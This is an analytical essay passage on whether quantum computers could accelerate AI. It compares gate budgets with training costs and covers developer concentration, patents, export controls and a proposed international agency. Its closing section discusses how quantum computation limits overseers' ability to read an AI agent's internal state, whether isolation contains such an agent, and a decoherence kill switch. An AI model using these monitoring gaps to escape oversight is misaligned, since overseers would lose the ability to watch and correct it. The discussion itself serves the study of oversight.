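The 70-qubit calculation by IBM and the University of Chicago took 15 minutes. According to Rojas, it used 2,415 two-qubit logical gates and 468 T gates. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes a version that encoded a 64-qubit circuit in only 76 physical qubits. "Error-corrected" is a generous label for this work, because the code detected errors and the researchers discarded the runs in which it found one. This cut the gate error rate tenfold. They could guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 means a perfect match with the intended state.

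Discarding runs with detected errors is practical only for short computations. If each gate has a 0.1% chance of a detectable error, about 9% of runs with 2,400 gates survive. With 100,000 gates, about 4 in 10⁴⁴ survive.

Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) soon contradicted the claim that classical computers couldn't keep up. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, they used eight GPUs to reproduce both of the calculations that the IBM team had posted, one with 70 qubits and one with 64, in about the same time as the quantum processor or less. Their 64-qubit samples had a fidelity of at least 0.908. T gates normally make a circuit hard to simulate, but the experiments allow them only where they don't affect the error detection. They therefore tend to fall near the end of the circuit, where they add little classical work. If the 70-qubit instance is the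 run that Rojas describes, as seems likely, checking it never required a supercomputer.

Quantinuum's results look more solid, although they are small in scale. The Vanguard USA reports an error rate of about seven in 100,000 for a simple two-qubit logical operation on Helios. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran HHL, the solver central to the training proposal, on error-corrected logical qubits. They also ran QAOA, an optimisation algorithm, using 12 logical qubits in the largest trial. The researchers say they did not show that the full computation was fault-tolerant, meaning that errors stay under control from start to finish.

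Google has been working to reduce the resources that T gates require. In *Bringing the magic*, Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced that magic state cultivation works on the company's hardware. The technique grows one reliable helper state in a small group of qubits, instead of purifying it from many poor copies. Helper states that need fewer qubits would let a machine prepare more of them at once, one of the ways Babbush and colleagues hoped to get faster gates.

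Companies that use single atoms as qubits have some of the earliest target dates. Infleqtion has a contract to install a fault-tolerant computer in Illinois in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* that the two companies presented a roadmap in June 2026 for reaching fault-tolerant computing within two years. But a fault-tolerant machine can still be far too small for AI, so these dates mean little unless we also know how many gates each machine could run.

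### What the roadmaps promise

IBM (2025) announced Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates, and its successor Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. The company's roadmap dates Starling to 2029 and Blue Jay to "2033+". In October 2026, IBM (2026) still expected to deliver its first fault-tolerant system in 2029. In another version of the roadmap, IBM lists machine learning among the expected uses of circuits with billions of gates, but also says that its plans are only goals and may change.

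A US Department of Energy competition has a nearer target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 "hard operations" by the end of 2028, according to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. Nobody has precisely defined "hard operations", but the term presumably means T gates or something similar. Oak Ridge National Laboratory puts IBM's record at 438 hard operations, slightly below Rojas's figure, so the target requires about a 230-fold improvement in two years. Congress has yet to approve most of the $215 million in prize money.

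The best outside judgment is from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which considers it more likely than not that someone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA reasons that different designs face different obstacles, so one could fail without the others failing. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative has evaluated more than 20 organisations against that goal. By October 2026, six companies had reached the final stage: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Quantinuum and QuEra were in the second stage and Google in the first. The list shows only active contracts, and DARPA does not present it as a ranking.

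Micah Stoutimore, managing director of DARPA's quantum benchmarking programme, says his team "increasingly" expects someone to succeed by 2033, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. This is decent evidence that useful quantum computers are coming, but a machine could pass DARPA's test by doing valuable chemistry and still be no use for training a neural network.

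The next table compares these gate budgets with the needs of the AI methods from earlier sections.

| Machine or task | Logical gates |
|---|---|
| IBM and University of Chicago, 2026 | 468 T gates |
| US target, end of 2028 | 10⁵ hard operations |
| Starling, 2029 | 10⁸ |
| Blue Jay, 2033 or later | 10⁹ |
| One training run with the newer type of solver | about 2×10¹² |
| Scoring one candidate with a model of 10¹¹ weights | 2×10¹³ |
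| Oracle sketching on ten trillion tokens | about 3×10¹⁷ |
| One training run in Wolf and colleagues' estimate | about 7×10¹⁷ |

Blue Jay falls short of the last figure by a factor of 700 million. The newer solver reduces that to a factor of about 2,000 if its unknown constants are small, but reading out the weights would still take at least a million such runs. The number of qubits is a much smaller problem. The training example needs 67 qubits to hold its list of variables, plus some helper qubits, and might fit even on Starling.

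IBM plans a tenfold increase in gates from Starling to Blue Jay, over four years or more. If gate counts kept growing tenfold every four years after 2033, they would reach 2×10¹² around 2046 and 7×10¹⁷ around 2068. Two points on a company's roadmap are weak evidence of a trend. These dates could be much too late, since IBM plans far faster growth before 2029, or too early, since neither machine has been built.

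### How the dates compare with AI forecasts

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months before the US target for a machine with 100 logical qubits. The forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) showed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. Starling might have been running for three years by then, but its gate budget would cover only a few millionths of the gates needed to score one answer from a large language model.

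Quantum computing has a better chance of shortening timelines if the later forecasts are right. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predictions. Both medians assume that it arrives before 2100. To meet the definition, the AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's automated researcher would be a much narrower achievement, so part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the different definitions.

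If the experts' median is right, quantum computers have more than twenty years to improve. AI progress has probably also slowed in that case, so a given speedup would save more time. With growth at the pace of Moore's law, a tenfold speedup would save nearly five years instead of ten months. The second and third premises of the warning are therefore most plausible together when classical AI progresses slowly. Slow progress doesn't make the first premise more plausible, because a later date for advanced AI does nothing to create a quantum algorithm that speeds up training.

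### AI that improves quantum computers

AI could also help the quantum machines arrive sooner. For example, researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra recently had language models design fault-tolerant circuits. A classical simulator scored each design, and the models used the scores to improve it. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports that, across eight tasks, the models cut the combined qubit and running-time requirements by factors ranging from about four to more than 9,100.

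Most of the gains came from reorganising the computation rather than trimming individual gates. For example, the models reused helper qubits, moved data instead of doing conditional arithmetic, and reconstructed intermediate results instead of storing them. On one decoding task, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400.

Improvements of this size could move the roadmaps by years. But the researchers measured them against reference designs, which are easy to beat when few people have tried to optimise them. Grover's algorithm and HHL have had far more attention, so similar gains are probably harder to find there. If a 9,100-fold gain did carry over entirely to gate counts, Wolf and colleagues' training run would still need about 8×10¹³ gates, or 80,000 times Blue Jay's budget. With the newer solver as well, it would need only about 2×10⁸ gates, which Blue Jay could run.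 A developer would still have to do the million readout runs and calculate the starting gradient on a classical computer, and the gradient calculation limits the saving to a factor of a hundred.

AI also already helps with error correction, for example through AlphaQubit. Infleqtion says an AI-assisted discovery halved the number of physical gates in an important logical operation. This is a company's claim about one operation, and a factor of two is small compared with the gaps in the table.

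Quantum computing would bring advanced AI forward only if it improved faster than classical computing, which also benefits from AI. Language models that can redesign a quantum circuit can also write faster code for GPUs. Quantum circuits probably have more room for easy gains, because fewer people have worked on them, but such gains run out. Gundlach and colleagues put the quantum slowdown at a factor of 10¹³. If quantum computers gained a factor of ten on GPUs every year, which nobody has shown, closing that gap would take 13 years. A quadratic speedup on a search of a trillion candidates would offset a factor of a million, so at that rate quantum computers would break even on the search after seven years.

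The argument is also somewhat circular, because AI has to be very capable before it can speed up quantum hardware that much. By then it may be most of the way to the advanced AI that the quantum hardware was supposed to bring sooner.

A new quantum algorithm would matter more than better circuits. An AI mathematician might find a short formula for a network's gradient that would restore the exponential advantage in training. It might instead prove that no such formula exists, or find a fast classical algorithm, as Ewin Tang did for recommendation systems.

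### Better chips through quantum simulation

Sevilla and Moreno asked whether quantum computers might improve ordinary computers through materials science. This route starts from a much stronger speedup than quantum machine learning does. The number of amplitudes needed to describe interacting electrons grows exponentially with the number of electrons. This makes exact classical methods impractical for large systems, but a quantum computer can represent the electrons directly. The input is short, mainly the positions and types of the atoms, and the output can be a single number, such as an energy. Data loading and readout are therefore less of a problem than in quantum machine learning, although preparing a good starting state can be hard.

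Early experiments already use quantum computers to simulate real materials. In a November press release, IBM (2026) says that its Nighthawk processor repeated a simulation of magnetic materials, first run with Oak Ridge, twelve times faster than before. The results agreed with neutron-beam measurements. In the same release, the energy company E.ON reports a fifteenfold speedup in quantum machine learning. Both speedups are relative to IBM's previous quantum processor, not a classical computer, so neither shows a quantum advantage.

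Even an accurate simulation only identifies a candidate material, which chemists then have to make and engineers have to fit into a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps. Intel's first chips with hafnium-based insulators came out in 2007, after roughly a decade of research. With a similar delay, a discovery on Starling in 2030 would reach AI data centres around 2040.

The effect on timelines could also be modest. Suppose that better materials raise the yearly growth from chips and spending from fivefold to sixfold, so that g goes from 15 to 18. A millionfold increase in effective compute would then take 4.8 years instead of 5.1, a saving of about four months. The saving would be larger if classical chips had stopped improving and a new material let them improve again. Classical simulation and AI models that predict the properties of materials could lead to the same discoveries, and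 they are available now. The physical case for a quantum speedup is stronger for the materials route, but the delay is probably longer, and the route seems unlikely to affect any AI that arrives before 2040.

### Which comes first

Sevilla and Moreno left open whether reliable quantum computers will arrive before artificial general intelligence. If the computers come first and someone finds a useful algorithm, the years-saved model applies, and the gain depends on how fast classical AI is still improving. Quantum computers might also be used for chemistry for years before anyone finds a way to use them for AI. A new algorithm could then take effect almost at once, because the hardware would already exist.

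If advanced AI arrives before useful quantum computers, it could help design them, but factories would still have to build them. A quantum speedup might then bring the next, more capable generation of AI sooner. If the first generation had already accelerated progress, the speedup would save less time than it would today.

Sevilla and Moreno also ask whether a future system would be a fully quantum agent or a classical agent that calls on a quantum computer for certain tasks. The classical agent looks far more likely, whichever technology arrives first. Blue Jay would run a billion gates in a whole computation, while a single GPU performs a million times that many operations every second. An AI with access to such a machine would have good reason to save it for problems like chemistry, where a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer steps, and to run everything else on ordinary chips.

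## Who would have the machines, and whether gaps between developers would widen

Capability concentration means that one or a few developers or governments have AI abilities that others cannot match. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count it among the systemic risks of AI, which can do harm even if no single AI system misbehaves. Quantum computers could increase this concentration only if some developers can use them and their rivals can't.

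Owning a quantum computer, having access to one and knowing how to use it are different. A start-up can rent an hour on IBM's hardware without owning the machine. A government laboratory could own a large machine and have nobody who can write a useful AI program for it. Ownership matters mainly because the owner decides who gets access. A developer needs both access and knowledge to benefit, so a monopoly on either would be enough to keep rivals out.

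### The argument for a lasting lead

Large quantum computers are so expensive and difficult to build that few organisations will succeed. The first to build one can patent some of its methods, keep others secret, and count on its government to stop exports to rivals. If the machine also speeds up AI, the owner can use its better AI for both AI research and quantum hardware development, and each round of improvements adds to its lead.

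Mauritz Kop makes the boldest version of this argument in his Futurium essay, which describes a winner-takes-all race whose winner could set global norms and governance for generations. He also warns that even if quantum AI creates abundance, it could leave a "Quantum Divide" between those who share in that abundance and those who don't. He cites a patent article he wrote with Mateo Aboy and Timo Minssen, but its data provide little support for the warning.

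Just Security's *Intellectual Property within the Quantum Innovation Value Chain* makes a more careful version of this argument, limited to patents. A patent on a basic technique, such as a way of reading out qubits, can block both the sale of anything built on it and the research needed to make a prototype. A company that makes everything from the chip to the software could then decide which smaller firms can connect their products to its machines, and a government could use the same chokepoints against other countries.

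The article cites a count of 9,905 quantum patents from 2,802 applicants between 2010 and 2020. The top 20 applicants had about 20% of the patents, or roughly 99 each, while the rest averaged fewer than three. Each of the top 20 therefore had only about 1% of the total on average, which is far from a monopoly. But patent counts don't measure importance, and a single patent on an unavoidable technique could matter more than a hundred others.

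### What the patent studies found

Kop, Aboy and Minssen (2022) asked in *Intellectual property in quantum computing and market power* whether overlapping patents, copyrights and trade secrets might give first movers too much market power. One fear was an "anticommons", in which so many people own pieces of a technology that nobody can use it. Kop and his colleagues examined patents granted from 2001 to 2021 in the official class for quantum computing.

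According to Kop's synopsis in *Innovation, Quantum-AI Technology & Law*, patenting grew by 42% a year, and 64.7% of the patents dated from 2018 or later. IBM, D-Wave and the defence company Northrop Grumman held the most. Google and the start-up Rigetti entered later but still built up significant portfolios, so the early holders had not shut them out. The data did not indicate that overprotection was already a problem.

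Patents normally expire 20 years after filing. A patent filed in 2015 will lapse in 2035, only two years after the earliest date for IBM's billion-gate Blue Jay. Many applications also fail, and anyone can then use what they disclosed. *Mapping the Patent Landscape of Quantum Technologies* (Aboy, Crespo and Minssen, 2026) extended a parallel study to October 2025 and again found that patent disclosures were adding to public knowledge of quantum technology.

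The project page for Stanford Law School's *Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property and Fair Competition* adds two reservations. Patent data don't include trade secrets or state secrets, and the lack of a problem might only reflect how young the field is. Both seem right, because a developer with a decisive method might never patent it, and companies have little reason to fight over patents on machines that earn almost nothing.

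Different patent statistics can also make different countries look dominant. MIT Sloan reports that China held 60% of quantum patents in 2024. *Mapping the global quantum ecosystem* (2025), by the OECD and EPO, puts the United States first with 31%, down from 41% five years earlier. That count includes only inventions whose owners sought protection in more than one country, which probably leaves out many Chinese patents. Kop and his colleagues found that the US patent office had granted 91% of the patents in their set, but foreign companies file there too.

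### Who builds quantum computers, and who can rent them

Google builds superconducting chips, and Microsoft is working on topological qubits, whose physical design is meant to make them resist errors. Amazon is developing its own chip and has a partnership with QuEra. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have announced no quantum computers. But OpenAI has long rented computing from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, so both might get access to quantum computers through these suppliers. In China, Alibaba and Baidu gave up their quantum laboratories in 2023 and 2024, although both kept working on AI.

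Most companies building quantum computers are not AI developers. The table follows the survey in *Bit by Qubit* (Zabelin and Allaway, 2026), an analysts' note for the data company PitchBook, with Diraq added.

| Hardware type | Main builders | Frontier AI developers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | IBM, Google, Rigetti, Origin Quantum | Google |
| Trapped ions | Quantinuum, IonQ | None |
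| Neutral atoms | QuEra, Pasqal, Atom Computing, Infleqtion | None |
| Photons | PsiQuantum, Xanadu, QBoson | None |
| Topological qubits | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Silicon spins | Diraq | None |

The market for today's machines looks even more crowded. MIT Sloan counts two dozen manufacturers selling more than 40 quantum processors. Physics World describes an index of over 200 processors from 17 countries, but says they remain far from what large-scale commercial use would require. OECD and EPO identify 4,622 organisations involved in quantum technology, of which 830 specialise in it. That figure includes universities and companies that make sensors or communication equipment.

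The relevant competitors are those that could build a machine capable of billions of reliable gates. The six companies in the final stage of DARPA's programme are a better guide to how many there are than the total of 4,622 organisations. Fewer than six may be relevant to AI, because some designs run much more slowly than others. If only the fast designs are useful, an AI developer might have just two or three possible suppliers.

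Investors are also narrowing the field. Zabelin and Allaway report that quantum computing raised a record $3.9 billion of venture capital in 2025 across 125 deals, with about $3.5 billion going into deals of $25 million or more. An industry survey, QED-C's *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026), found that companies increasingly expect the field to contract but remain confident about their own prospects, and suggests that they foresee consolidation. However, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Schrodinger's Quantum Market* argues that the technology is still too uncertain for a meaningful analysis of competition, which is a good reason not to predict a monopoly or rule one out.

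Anyone with a credit card can use a small quantum computer. IBM rents out its own machines, and Amazon and Microsoft offer machines made by other companies. In 2025 IBM charged $96 a minute for pay-as-you-go use and gave anyone about ten free minutes a month. A year of continuous use at that price would cost around $50 million, which a large AI developer could afford. Ordinary customers wait in a shared queue, and those with bigger contracts can reserve time.

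Nobody can yet rent a quantum machine that would speed up AI, so today's prices are a poor guide to future access. Limited capacity could restrict access more than price does. A machine like Blue Jay would need about five and a half hours for a full-length run, so it could complete only about 1,600 a year. The quantum training method of Liu and colleagues might need a million runs just to read out a hundred weights. If such methods ever became useful, a single developer could fill every large machine in the world, leaving others to wait.

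### What governments fund, own and restrict

In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give about $2 billion to nine companies. Half would go to IBM for a quantum chip factory, according to FedScoop's *Commerce announces $2 billion in quantum computing incentives for nine companies*. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries would get $375 million for its own factory, Diraq $38 million, and the other six companies $100 million each. In return, the government would take minority stakes without control.

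On September 8 the department signed final awards worth $775 million in total with five of the nine companies: GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). IBM's $1 billion award was not among them. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) found that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum handed over shares worth their full $100 million awards at signing, while about half of the cash depends on later milestones.

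The US government seems to be funding several competing designs rather than picking one winner. MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils $2B Quantum Push Under CHIPS Act* quotes an official who calls it a "portfolio approach", and the awards cover five types of hardware. Jacobs reports in *The US government is spending $2 billion on quantum computing* that some analysts think the technology is too experimental for public ownership. If several designs succeed, though, the programme will have made a monopoly less likely within the United States. The factories could also make one less likely if they serve rival designers, but they could become chokepoints if they don't.

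China's latest five-year plan puts quantum technology first among future industries, ahead of AI and semiconductors. Zabelin and Allaway estimate China's state funding for quantum technology at $27.5 billion, out of more than $60 billion that governments have committed worldwide. They warn that figures for private investment understate China's effort because so much of it is public. Europe has many quantum start-ups, but they raise less money than American ones. The OECD and EPO found that US companies had received about 60% of all recorded quantum funding, with only about 30% of the start-ups. The EU buys quantum computers for public research centres through EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, which gives academics access to machines that no AI developer owns.

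Restrictions have grown along with the funding. Since September 2024 the United States has required licences to export quantum computers above certain combinations of size and accuracy, starting at 34 physical qubits. Several allies, including Britain, France and Japan, have similar rules. Another US rule, in force since January 2025, bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers.

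Export controls are more likely to produce two groups of countries with separate suppliers, each group with a few leading developers, than a single global winner. Controls could preserve a lead, as the argument for concentration assumes, but China already has its own builders, and restrictions give it more reason to support them. Countries in neither group could be left with no access. Some dependence on suppliers would remain even within a group. EPO's *Inventions in quantum technologies surge five-fold in last decade* points to growing concentration in the supply of industrial diamonds, aluminium oxide and certain metal salts.

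### AI is already concentrated

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At that rate, nearly $2 billion a day, they would spend as much in about two days as the quantum industry raised from venture investors in its record year. One day's spending would roughly match the entire American award programme.

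The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. Most AI developers depend on Nvidia's processors, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. Quantum computing has six types of hardware and no dominant supplier yet. A developer locked out of one quantum design could try another, which is harder with AI chips.

However, the two markets are linked. Three of the four big spenders already have quantum programmes, and Zabelin and Allaway list Nvidia among the leading investors in quantum start-ups. Any of these companies could buy a promising quantum firm for what it spends in a few days or weeks. A useful quantum computer would therefore be more likely to strengthen the leading developers than to put a newcomer ahead of them. Most of the resulting concentration would have existed anyway, so it would be hard to attribute to quantum computing.

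### Two developers four months apart

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B, and the effective compute of both grows 15-fold a year, the fastest rate in the earlier table of time saved. A then has 15^(1/3), or about 2.5 times, as much effective compute as B. Suppose also that one of them gains exclusive use of a quantum computer that runs part of its work ten times faster at no extra cost. No known method achieves this, so the example is hypothetical.

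If a fraction f of the work gets the speedup, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (1 − 0.9f), and the earlier formula for time saved converts this into months. For f = 30%, the overall speedup is 1.37 and the gain is 1.4 months.

| Share of work sped up | Overall speedup | Months gained | If A has the machine | If B has the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.4 | A leads by 4.4 months | A leads by 3.6 months |
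| 30% | 1.37 | 1.4 | A leads by 5.4 months | A leads by 2.6 months |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.6 | A leads by 6.6 months | A leads by 1.4 months |
| 66% | 2.46 | 4.0 | A leads by 8.0 months | Level |
| 90% | 5.26 | 7.4 | A leads by 11.4 months | B leads by 3.4 months |

The gap widens if A, the leader, has the quantum computer and narrows if B has it, but B overtakes A only if the computer speeds up at least about two-thirds of B's work. That share is much smaller when progress is slower. If effective compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, a four-month lead would give A just 1.17 times B's effective compute, and B would draw level with a speedup on 16% of its work.

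The result changes if A has to pay for the machine. If A spends 20% of its computing budget on a quantum computer that turns out to be useless, it can do only 80% as much work on GPUs, so it loses about a month and its lead shrinks to three months. If the quantum computer instead speeds up 30% of the work tenfold, the same purchase gains A less than two weeks.

So far in this example, the extra lead is temporary. If A has exclusive use of the machine for a year and B then gets an equally good one, B makes the same one-off gain and the gap returns to four months. The extra six weeks would matter a great deal only if something decisive happened during that year.

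A lasting lead would require the gains to compound. Suppose better AI research raises A's growth from 15-fold to 20-fold a year while it has sole use of the machine, which is a generous assumption for an overall speedup of 1.37. Each year then adds about 1.3 months to the lead. After two years the lead is nearly eight months, and when B gets a machine, a gap of around six months remains instead of four. The extra two months are a real advantage, but for A to pull away for good, the quantum computer would have to raise its growth rate much more than this, or B would have to lose access to investors, chips and staff because it had fallen behind.

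### Would access and knowledge spread?

Cloud services are the best reason to think exclusive use would not last. A company that has spent billions on a machine usually wants paying customers, and most of the builders in the table have no AI models of their own to protect. Google and Microsoft face a harder choice, because their best customers might include rival AI developers.

*Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* (Huizing Lemstra and Propp, 2026) discusses a proposed market in which people trade time on a global quantum network like any other commodity. It also cites the worry that dependence on shared machines could create political vulnerabilities. Renting spreads the benefits of a quantum computer, but the owner keeps control and can raise prices, give its own researchers priority or cut off a customer.

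Algorithms have so far spread faster than hardware. Grover's search and HHL have been public for years, and Google researchers have published many of the best results on quantum machine learning, including unfavourable ones. Ko and Kwon (2025), in *Prominence of corporate science in quantum computing research*, analysed about 30,000 papers and found that companies increasingly publish influential research on quantum computing. According to World IP Review, companies have commercial reasons to publish an algorithm, because doing so prevents others from patenting it, encourages people to use it and improves the company's reputation.

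These reasons would weaken if an algorithm sped up AI training. Leading AI developers used to publish their methods in detail too, and many stopped once the methods became valuable. OpenAI disclosed neither the size nor the training method of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. A developer with a secret quantum algorithm could gain an exclusive lead by running it on a rented quantum computer. Knowledge of the algorithm might be easier to monopolise than access to quantum computers, but it is harder to keep, because researchers change jobs and a rival who learns that a speedup exists will start looking for it.

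The memory advantage that Zhao and colleagues describe might favour smaller organisations, because a university could plausibly afford a machine with 60 logical qubits long before it could afford a large data centre. But the method would mainly help a small laboratory process streams of data too large to store, and would not let it train a competitive language model.

Wide access also makes oversight harder, because a regulator can talk to five owners much more easily than to five thousand customers. Each owner could keep records of who used its machine and refuse dangerous jobs, but blind quantum computing would let customers hide their computations even from the operator. Huizing Lemstra and Propp note that such technical privacy guarantees can't settle who is responsible for what happens. Policies that spread quantum computing to limit capability concentration could therefore make AI development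 harder to supervise.

### An "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI"

Kop proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Futurium's *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, the agency would enforce a global body of quantum law, discourage an arms race and use safeguards to stop the spread of dangerous quantum-AI technology, and it might also oversee a United Nations treaty. Kop criticises unilateral export controls for splitting the world into incompatible systems, and wants the United States and China to cooperate again where their interests allow. In the abstract of Kop's *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, Kop says more cautiously that the agency "warrants serious examination".

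Researchers have debated an IAEA for ordinary AI since 2023, and most of the objections apply here too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the common ones. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, AI develops faster than institutions do, and private companies play a much larger part than they did in nuclear weapons. Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

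*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that agreement can grow through summits and scientific reports, and that the IAEA started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Today 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it and accept intrusive inspections. The paper also addresses the objection that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible software. That objection is weaker for quantum computers, which are bulky machines with unusual cooling systems or lasers and few suppliers.

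A quantum agency would, however, have trouble deciding what to control. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, but nobody knows how many logical qubits or gates would make a quantum computer dangerous as a tool for AI, because nobody has an algorithm that would make it dangerous in that way. The agency could set its threshold at the estimated size needed to break encryption, but it would then be guarding against a different danger.

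The proposal also has conflicting aims. Kop wants the agency to prevent a "Quantum Divide" and share the benefits widely, but stopping a technology from spreading preserves the lead of those who already have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of his models, recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and offers its other members help with civilian nuclear power in return for doing without nuclear weapons. A quantum version would need a similar bargain, perhaps guaranteed time on shared machines, and Kop favours joint research centres like the physics laboratory CERN. But nuclear power stations and bombs are different objects, whereas the same quantum computer could be used both to simulate new drugs and to train AI systems.

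*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining international inspections with checks built into AI chips, so that countries could prove compliance without revealing everything they compute. It also warns that regulated companies might capture the agency, and that export controls would remain with national governments. An agency of this kind that covered all advanced AI could add quantum computers to its remit later if they turned out to matter. This seems more sensible than founding a separate quantum agency now, since the concentration that governments could currently act on is in GPUs and data centres.

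## Inspecting and checking a quantum computation

An inspector may be able to check an AI system's answer without being able to see what the system is doing while it runs, and the reverse is also possible. Nobody can read the intermediate state of a quantum computer while it factors a number, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. An inspector can read every number inside a large classical neural network and still not know whether its answer is right.

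Kop's warning about monitoring concerns what an inspector can see inside a running system, but his essay on Futurium doesn't work through an example. The physics is real, but how much it matters depends on which part of the AI system is quantum.

### Why nobody can simply look

Measuring a qubit in the middle of a computation usually ruins the result. An obvious way around this would be to copy the qubit and measure the copy, but the no-cloning theorem rules it out. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one that starts in |0⟩. It would turn |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩, and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a superposition separately. If the original is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine must therefore produce

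(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

But two independent copies of the original would be in the state

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)

The machine has entangled the two qubits instead of copying one, so measuring the "copy" also collapses the original. The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown states. Anyone with the circuit and its input can prepare the same state again, and most inspection methods rely on doing so many times.

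Full tomography uses such repetitions to reconstruct the whole state. Describing a general state of n qubits, including noise, takes 4ⁿ − 1 numbers, or about 10³⁰ for 50 qubits. At one preparation per number and a million preparations a second, that would take about 40 quadrillion years. A noiseless 50-qubit state has only 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes. Sevilla and Moreno note that the number of repetitions grows at least in proportion to the number of amplitudes, so even this case would take about 36 years at the same rate.

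An inspector rarely needs the whole state. Classical shadows, which Zhao and colleagues used to read out a trained classifier, can estimate many chosen properties from the same measurements. In the standard version, estimating M properties that each involve k qubits takes roughly

3ᵏ × ln(M) / ε²

runs for an error of ε, ignoring constant factors. Fifty qubits have 1,225 pairs, and nine basic correlations describe each pair, so M is 11,025. With an error of 0.1, about 8,400 runs are enough to estimate all of them. The inspector can even choose the properties after taking the measurements. But a property that involves all 50 qubits could need more than 10²³ runs, so this version works only for features that are visible in a few qubits at a time.

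Every run also takes as long as the original computation. At five and a half hours per full-length run, 8,400 runs would take IBM's planned Blue Jay more than five years.

### What this does to oversight

Sevilla and Moreno turn these facts into two rules of thumb. "Quantum obfuscation" means there is no efficient way to read a quantum computer's state while it is operating. "Quantum isolation" means a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without its state becoming at least partly classical.

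Sevilla and Moreno then distinguish two strategies for making AI safe. In incentive design, researchers verify in advance that an agent's design gives it reason to pursue good goals. An argument about an agent's incentives holds equally well on a GPU and on a quantum computer. Although a quantum agent might be able to compute far more, they argue that a design is not really safe if its safety depends on the agent lacking computing power.

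Active oversight means monitoring an agent while it runs and stepping in if something looks wrong. Quantum obfuscation can interfere with this if the monitor needs to read the agent's internal state, but not if it only watches what the agent does in the world. Sevilla and Moreno examine three sets of alignment research proposals and identify four areas of active oversight where quantum computing might matter. One is automatic safeguards that react to an agent's internal state. Sevilla and Moreno suggest building such a safeguard into the quantum computation, but leave open how well this would work.

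Sevilla and Moreno argue that shielding a quantum computer from its surroundings, as the isolation rule requires, does not safely contain an AI running on it. The shielding protects the computation from disturbance, but the machine still produces outputs, and these can affect the world. An overseer also can't detect outside contact by checking whether the state has collapsed, because the check would itself collapse it.

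The distinction between the two strategies seems right, but active oversight matters more now than it did at the time of the 2019 review. Today's leading systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody has verified their incentives in advance. Overseers therefore depend heavily on watching what these systems do, and quantum computing could weaken that kind of oversight.

Stopping a quantum computation is much easier than reading it. Kop's essay proposes "control via decoherence", a kill switch that would force a dangerous agent's quantum processor into a classical state. Kop calls the idea speculative, but measuring all the qubits would do this. The switch would not stop any part of the agent that runs on classical computers.

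### Where the quantum part sits

The easiest system to inspect is one that developers train on a quantum computer and then store as ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues' training method and Zhao and colleagues' classifier would both produce such a system. An inspector can copy the finished weights, run the model on a GPU and test it like any other. The inspector loses only part of the training history, because Liu and colleagues' method reads out the weights every 100 steps, while a developer using classical training can save them after every step.

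A classical agent might instead call on a quantum computer for particular tasks. Sevilla and Moreno point out that an overseer could still read the inputs and outputs of each quantum subroutine. The overseer could also read the circuit, because a classical computer has to send it to the quantum computer as a list of gates. They could log every call and rerun suspicious ones. But a circuit with a billion gates can be as hard to understand as a neural network with a billion weights.

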